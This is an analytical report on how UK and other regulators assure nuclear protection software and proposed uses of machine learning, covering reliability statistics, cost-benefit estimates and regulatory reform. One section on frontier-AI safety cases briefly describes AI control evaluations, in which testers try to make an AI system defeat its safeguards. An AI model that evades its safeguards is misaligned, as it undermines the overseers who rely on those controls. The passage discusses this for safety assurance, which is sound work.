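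ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes possible uses of machine learning. In one, a network would examine X-ray images of welds and sort those with defects from those without. The target was the current industry standard, which is to detect 90% of serious defects at 95% confidence. Finding all of 29 randomly chosen defects would be enough to support that claim. In another, a network would watch video of radioactive sludge dropping and estimate how runny it is, to help an operator decide how full to fill a container. The preliminary aim was to get at least two out of every three drops right.

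A third network would pick out items of radioactive waste for sorting. At the time, it detected about 80% of them. A gamma detector that did not use AI would check the items it identified. The existing manual process had sent no waste to the wrong place, and the developers wanted to match that record while working faster.

ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why these ideas would be incompatible with existing regulation, though it stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position. The finding has little bearing on protection systems, because all the networks were fixed, did one narrow task with images, and had other safeguards around them. Another limitation is that one of the project's stated aims was to accelerate the use of AI. However, in the same report, ONR summarises newer research by Adelard, which found that researchers do not yet have suitable ways to assure safety where failure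 would have significant consequences. ONR still sees signs that a suitable overall design could make some uses of AI acceptable.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) places the British nuclear industry early in the first of three phases towards using AI. It suggests that regulators might accept the first AI components, in jobs that need little reliability, during a second phase lasting one to five years. More critical uses, such as systems in control rooms, would come in a third phase lasting three to ten years. Adelard also suggests that, for AI systems, ONR consider replacing the two-part argument with more detailed claims about a system's properties, each with its own evidence. This would suit networks better, but it would also remove the requirement that is hardest for them to meet.

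### AI that advises people

The three regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how far the system acts by itself. An AI protection algorithm ranks high on both, because a failure could cause serious harm and nobody has time to check its output before the plant responds. So it must work properly, or a more robust system must limit the harm. An AI tool that helps design a safety system could also cause serious harm, but engineers have time to check its suggestions.

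Even AI with no safety role can affect the protection system. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of a tool that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. If the turbine then fails more often, the reactor has to trip more often. If this doubled the demands on the protection system from one a year to two, the system would fail twice as often, even though its pfd had not changed.

A human check can also be weaker than it looks. In the weld example, a radiographer would review every image the AI marked as having a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. Suppose the AI misses 10% of serious defects and the radiographer reviews 5% of the cleared images. Even a perfect radiographer would find only one in 20 of the missed defects, and 9.5% of all serious defects would still get through. The regulators also warn that people may stop checking a system that is usually right.

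AI can also draft documents. In the draft SAPs of 2026, ONR asks the owner of a safety case to oversee any part that AI helped to generate and to make sure it is fit for purpose. Readers should be told if AI substantially influenced the content or analysis. Disclosure matters for independence as well as accuracy, because the maker and the independent assessors may overlook the same mistake if they rely on the same language model.

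In its report on the second sandbox, ONR mentions that it also supports trials of language models to assist with its own regulatory work.

Adelard expects ready-made products to contain more and more code written by language models. This code differs from a learned protection system because assessors can trace, analyse and test it like any other code, although they may have to ask new questions about how the maker produced it.

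### Limiting what depends on the network

Most proposals for using AI safely try to make the plant's safety depend as little as possible on the learned component. Adelard's two reports describe several arrangements, each of which would support a different claim:

| Arrangement | What the licensee would claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional equipment limits the AI's output | Every output the AI can produce is safe | Showing that the AI is useful, since a random number generator would be equally safe |
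| A conventional protection system backs up an AI trip | The conventional system can protect the plant if the AI fails to act | False alarms from the AI |
| A monitor watches the AI's inputs and outputs | The monitor detects dangerous failures in time | Defining what is safe without knowing the right answer |
| A simpler learned model can veto the main one | The simpler model blocks unsafe actions | Justifying the simpler model |
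| Engineers or a simulation check each proposal before use | No unsafe proposal reaches the plant | Finding a reliable check and enough time to do it |
| The AI reduces a greater risk elsewhere | The overall risk is ALARP | Estimating how often the AI will fail |

The second arrangement is the closest to that of an ordinary reactor. If either system can trip the reactor and the AI cannot block the conventional one, adding the AI cannot make the overall pfd worse. The licensee could claim the conventional system's pfd and take no credit for the AI. If ONR instead credited the AI with a pfd of 0.3, the figure it accepts for software without a full case, the calculated overall pfd would fall to about a third, provided the two systems failed independently.

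That small gain could bring many false alarms. A network that checks the plant once a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a false alarm, the reactor would trip needlessly about 32 times a year. Voting between four copies of the same network would help little if they all received similar readings. Even if the licensee claimed no credit for the network's ability to trip the reactor when needed, it would therefore need a strong case that the network would rarely trip the reactor needlessly.

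Monitors have limits too. Some networks produce a confidence score with each answer, but Adelard warns against treating it as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. A monitor could restrict the network to situations similar to those the network was tested in, but this would lose much of the benefit of using AI.

The ALARP argument in the last row works best where people currently face a risk that AI could remove. For example, a robot could take over work in a glovebox and reduce workers' radiation doses. The argument is harder to make for a reactor's protection system, because conventional equipment already does the job without exposing anyone.

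### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Some researchers want developers of general-purpose AI, such as large language models, to make safety cases as well. In *Affirmative Safety*, Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues (2024) draw on risk management in nuclear safety and other fields. They argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep risks below limits that a regulator sets. Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* and point out that the nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases.

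The burden of proof carries over easily, since a regulator can require a developer to justify its system whatever the technology. Independent assessment does too, if the assessors get enough access to the model. Limits on claims also carry over. Suppose a developer tests a model on 2,995 randomly chosen harmful requests and it refuses them all. The developer can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 such requests. If the public sends a million of them a day, the model could still fail a thousand times a day.

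The nuclear approach also depends on engineers being able to list the main kinds of reactor accident and estimate how often each will occur. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, because its users keep finding new uses and some deliberately look for weaknesses. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) describes one alternative. A team of testers tries to make an AI system defeat its safeguards, and the developer then argues that the safeguards will work at least as well in service. This argument does not need an operational profile (an estimate of typical use), but it fails if the testers miss an attack that the real system finds.

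A reactor also has a defined safe state, in which it is shut down and its fuel is cooled. Switching off an AI model stops it from doing more, but does not withdraw dangerous information it has already given out or recover a stolen copy. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen suggest arguments that do not always need a safe state. A developer might show that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted despite its abilities. The first argument resembles Adelard's claim that every possible output is safe, and it becomes harder to make as models become more capable.

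Finally, a nuclear safety case describes a particular version of a system, whereas AI developers often change their models and safeguards. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking the claims in a safety case to measurements that developers continue to collect, so that they know when to revise it. But if a new version behaves differently, the developer still needs new evidence that it is safe, and a nuclear licensee would have to produce that evidence before using the new version.

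## Is the approach worth its cost?

No figures exist for how many accidents the UK approach prevents or how much more it costs than a less demanding one, and both are needed to decide whether it is worth its cost. However, there is a useful record of how digital protection systems fail in service, and some evidence of how much effort it takes to justify them.

### How digital protection systems fail

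One of the longest records comes from seven American reactors that use computers to calculate how close the fuel is to overheating. Bickel (2008), in *Risk implications of digital reactor protection system operating experience*, reviewed their history from 1984 to 2006, about 145 years of combined operation. He found 141 failure events, roughly one per reactor per year. In 26 of them a common cause degraded several channels at once, usually because redundant sensors or channels were out of calibration. Six were more serious because staff had loaded the wrong constants into every channel.

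One of those six involved a mistake in the software itself. Programmers had changed the program to switch to a backup sensor if the first one failed, and to keep using the last good reading if the backup failed too. If several sensors had failed, the program would have relied on an old reading indefinitely and could have missed a real emergency. Testing before release did not reveal the mistake. A review found it after the program had run for more than 2,700 hours. The mistake caused no harm.

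In an article for Nuclear Engineering International, Bickel later extended the record to cover 1979 to 2008. He counted 40 common cause events, but this was still the one software error. He estimated that it contributed about 1.8 in 100,000 to the system's pfd, averaged over the whole record. The average is low largely because someone found the error within four months. His figures imply that, while the error was in service, it would have made the system fail on about 1 demand in 150. If such an error had lasted ten years, the average would have been about 6 in 10,000.

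Mistakes in hardwired systems can go unnoticed for years. Bickel describes two that analysts found at the American plant Millstone 1 after about ten years of operation. In one, the failure of a single relay could have stopped the emergency generators from supplying the plant's equipment. In the other, crossed wires would have sent emergency cooling water to a broken pipe loop instead of an intact one. Both mistakes were in complex relay logic, so they support ONR's preference for a simple backup more than its preference for one without computers.

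More recent American data cover digital equipment throughout the plant. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, examines 1,580 event reports from 2016 to 2023. Only 43 involved digital failures, 23 of them in hardware and 20 in software. These failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips. Turbine and feedwater controls accounted for about 40% of the digital failures, and reactor protection systems for about 7%.

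The same report summarises two earlier reviews. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, studied 322 events from 1987 to 2006, 49 of them in safety systems. In 27 of those 49, redundant channels shared a defect, but none of the defects disabled a whole safety system. The worst software flaw, in an automatic self-test, could have blocked the signal to inject emergency cooling water. A European review of international reports from 2013 to 2018 described relays on emergency diesel generators that turned out, years after installation, to contain software. ONR's rules on smart devices are meant to control this risk.

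The supplier of TELEPERM XS, the platform for the UK EPR's main protection system, reports an even better record. According to *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, by Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues, the platform's processors have run for 250 million hours in more than 60 reactors in 11 countries without a common cause failure of the software.

### Could this record support a claim of 1 in 10,000?

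Service experience is far too limited to support that figure. The seven American reactors tripped automatically 76 times in Bickel's longer record. Even if every trip was a genuine demand and the computers never missed one, this would support a pfd of only about 1 in 26 at 95% confidence. Supporting 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence would take almost 30,000 demands without a failure. If all of the world's 440 or so reactors ran the same program and each faced one demand a year, reaching that number would take about 68 years.

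Most of the 250 million hours passed without an emergency, so they are less informative than they look. If 60 reactors had each used TELEPERM XS for 20 years and faced one demand a year, they would have met 1,200 demands, enough to support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 400 demands. Enzinna and colleagues argue that ordinary hours are still evidence of the operating system's reliability, because it repeats the same cycle whether or not there is an emergency. That argument is reasonable, but it does not cover the program written for each plant, for which they recommend expert judgement guided by IEC 61508.

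Better records would help. The NRC found that the American industry's database does not record how many hours software has run or how many demands it has faced, and software that never fails does not appear in it at all. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) conclude in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that the data cannot yet support routine reliability estimates. The database also gives no cause for 61% of software-related events.

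The scarcity of software failures does not show whether regulators worry too much about software. Failures may be scarce because regulators worry, or they might have been scarce anyway. Nobody has a comparable group of protection systems built with less care that could show which explanation is right.

Enzinna and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of failures in digital control equipment begin with maintenance or updates after installation. Checking the code will not stop a technician from loading the wrong constants into four channels years later. Another month spent on controlling plant data might therefore prevent more failures than another month of static analysis.

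### What does it cost to justify the software?

The clearest British figure is still Welbourne's 250 person-years for Sizewell B. That covers the whole demonstration, including work any regulator would have wanted, so the extra effort due to the British approach was smaller by an unknown amount. The designers of the UK EPR had to add a non-computer protection system and plan thousands of statistical tests, but there is no public cost figure for either. There are therefore no good data to support a claim that British software assurance has added a particular sum to the cost of a reactor.

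Evidence from abroad is no clearer. The Finnish regulator questioned the control systems at Olkiluoto 3 in December 2008 and did not approve their overall design until 2014. The reactor began regular production in 2023, 14 years late. The dispute probably contributed to the delay, but the builders had many other problems during those years. Flamanville 3 reached the French grid in December 2024, 12 years late, after trouble with welds and the steel of the reactor vessel. These delays don't show how much it costs to justify software, and both happened under other countries' rules.

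### When would the money be well spent?

The value of extra assurance depends partly on whether the reactor has an independent backup, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose extra assurance reduces a protection system's probability of failure on demand from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The reactor runs for 60 years with one demand a year, and every failure of protection causes an accident costing £100 billion. Without a backup, the extra assurance prevents 0.054 accidents on average, which is worth £5.4 billion. If there is an independent backup that fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the benefit falls to £5.4 million.

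At £150,000 per person-year, an effort the size of Sizewell B's would cost £37.5 million. That is far less than the benefit if the computer has no backup, but about seven times the benefit if it has one. In the second case, a licensee and ONR could reasonably disagree about whether the cost was grossly disproportionate. Extra assurance is therefore worth most for faults that only the computer can handle, or where the backup may not be independent.

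Bickel argues for a less demanding target of 5 in 10,000 for the electronics that trip a reactor. His formula for the chance of a failed shutdown is:

(sensors + electronics + breakers) × operators + control rods

One analysis uses failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 for the sensors, 1.4 in 100,000 for the breakers, 1 in 100 for operators failing to trip the reactor by hand, and 1.2 in a million for jammed control rods. In risk models for American plants, lowering the electronics' failure probability below 5 in 10,000 did not measurably reduce the frequency of core damage.

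The formula gives these results:

| Pfd of the electronics | Chance that shutdown fails |
|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 | 7.3 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 in a million |

Improving the electronics to one failure in 10,000 more than halves the chance of a failed shutdown, but a further tenfold improvement reduces it by only about a quarter. This is a good argument against pursuing one failure in a billion, as the EPR's designers did, when the control rods are far more likely to jam. The argument is weaker for faults that leave operators no time to act. The protection system also starts emergency cooling, and the control rods don't limit how reliably it can do that.

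### The reformers' case

The British government appointed the economist John Fingleton in 2025 to lead a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and makes 47 recommendations. According to ONR's summary, reposted in nuclear-news' *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), the central finding is that the regulatory framework had come to require more process than the risks warranted.

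Fingleton blames incentives more than individuals. The system punishes failure but cannot reward success, so everyone in it becomes cautious. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has little financial reason to challenge a disproportionate demand. The same incentives could well affect software. An inspector who asks for 50,000 tests instead of 5,000 does not pay for the extra months of testing, and a supplier may find it easier to pass on the cost than to argue.

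Fingleton's proposals include a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to make final decisions on major questions, and a national standard for tolerable risk set by the government instead of regulators. He also wants safety cases to become documents that operators use, rather than paperwork for winning approval. He says he does not intend to weaken safety and expects simpler processes to improve it.

The review's evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Fingleton does not directly reference the consultation responses or the material supporting the case studies, so that people could speak openly. The core recommendations in his summary concern nuclear regulation in general and do not address the limit of 1 in 10,000 or the need for a backup that does not use computers.

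### What has changed so far?

In its March 2026 response, the UK government accepted "the principle" of all 47 recommendations. The Chancellor promised to carry out the planned measures by December 2027 (*Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry*, 2026).

In June, ONR replaced two guides on safety cases with a new one, TAG-001. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, the aim was to remove unnecessary detail and help licensees produce documents they actually use. The new guide covers safety cases in general and does not replace TAG 046.

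In September ONR published a policy on relevant good practice, which lets inspectors consider practice from other countries and industries. A licensee might now find it easier to cite American or aviation practice for its software, but would still have to show that the practice suits a reactor.

World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR has also formed a group to coordinate the various regulators and is making Generic Design Assessment more flexible. Progress elsewhere has been slower. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the government's clarifications, including on definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

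### The case for keeping the demands

Regulators of protection software cannot easily learn from their mistakes. Suppose Britain had ten reactors, each with one demand a year. With a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000, a protection system would fail at one of them about once in 1,000 years. If weaker assurance let the pfd rise to 1 in 1,000, there would be a failure about once a century. Reformers would see the savings at once, but decades could pass before anyone noticed the higher failure rate, and by then the same weakness might be in every plant.

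Defenders of the approach can also argue that much of the cost comes from learning about a requirement too late, as the EPR's designers did with their third protection system. Agreeing at the start on the evidence needed, as the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires, could prevent delay without lowering the standard.

Shorter guidance could work against this. If ONR cut the detail on tests and checks from TAG 046, as it has from the draft principle EDS.21, a supplier might not learn what an inspector wanted until the design was well advanced. Fingleton acknowledges that prescriptive rules are valued for their predictability and can help control costs. Removing duplicated text should save money, but overall costs could rise if ONR also removed the only clear statement of what it expects.

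Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief executive, told S&P Global that the changes to safety cases would need a new mindset among regulators and industry. A shorter guide would not stop inspectors from asking for as much evidence as before.

### Which reforms would affect protection software?

Many of Fingleton's proposals, such as those on planning and wildlife, have nothing to do with software. Others could affect it indirectly:

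| Reform | Possible effect on protection software |
|---|---|
| A national standard for tolerable risk | Allowing an accident ten times as often would make the required pfd ten times less strict |
| A Commission for Nuclear Regulation | It could settle a major dispute, such as whether a reactor needs a hardwired backup |
| Simpler safety cases | Less repetition, but the same technical evidence unless TAG 046 changes |
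| Wider sources of good practice | More room to argue for methods from other countries and industries |
| Closer work with foreign regulators | Less repeated assessment of a platform that another country has already examined |

The questions specific to software are narrower: how many statistical tests are reasonable, how much of the supplier's analysis independent assessors should repeat, and when a second computer can serve as the backup. Licensees and ONR could answer them better if they published the hours spent on each check and the faults it found. That would show which checks find faults that the others miss, and which mostly add cost.
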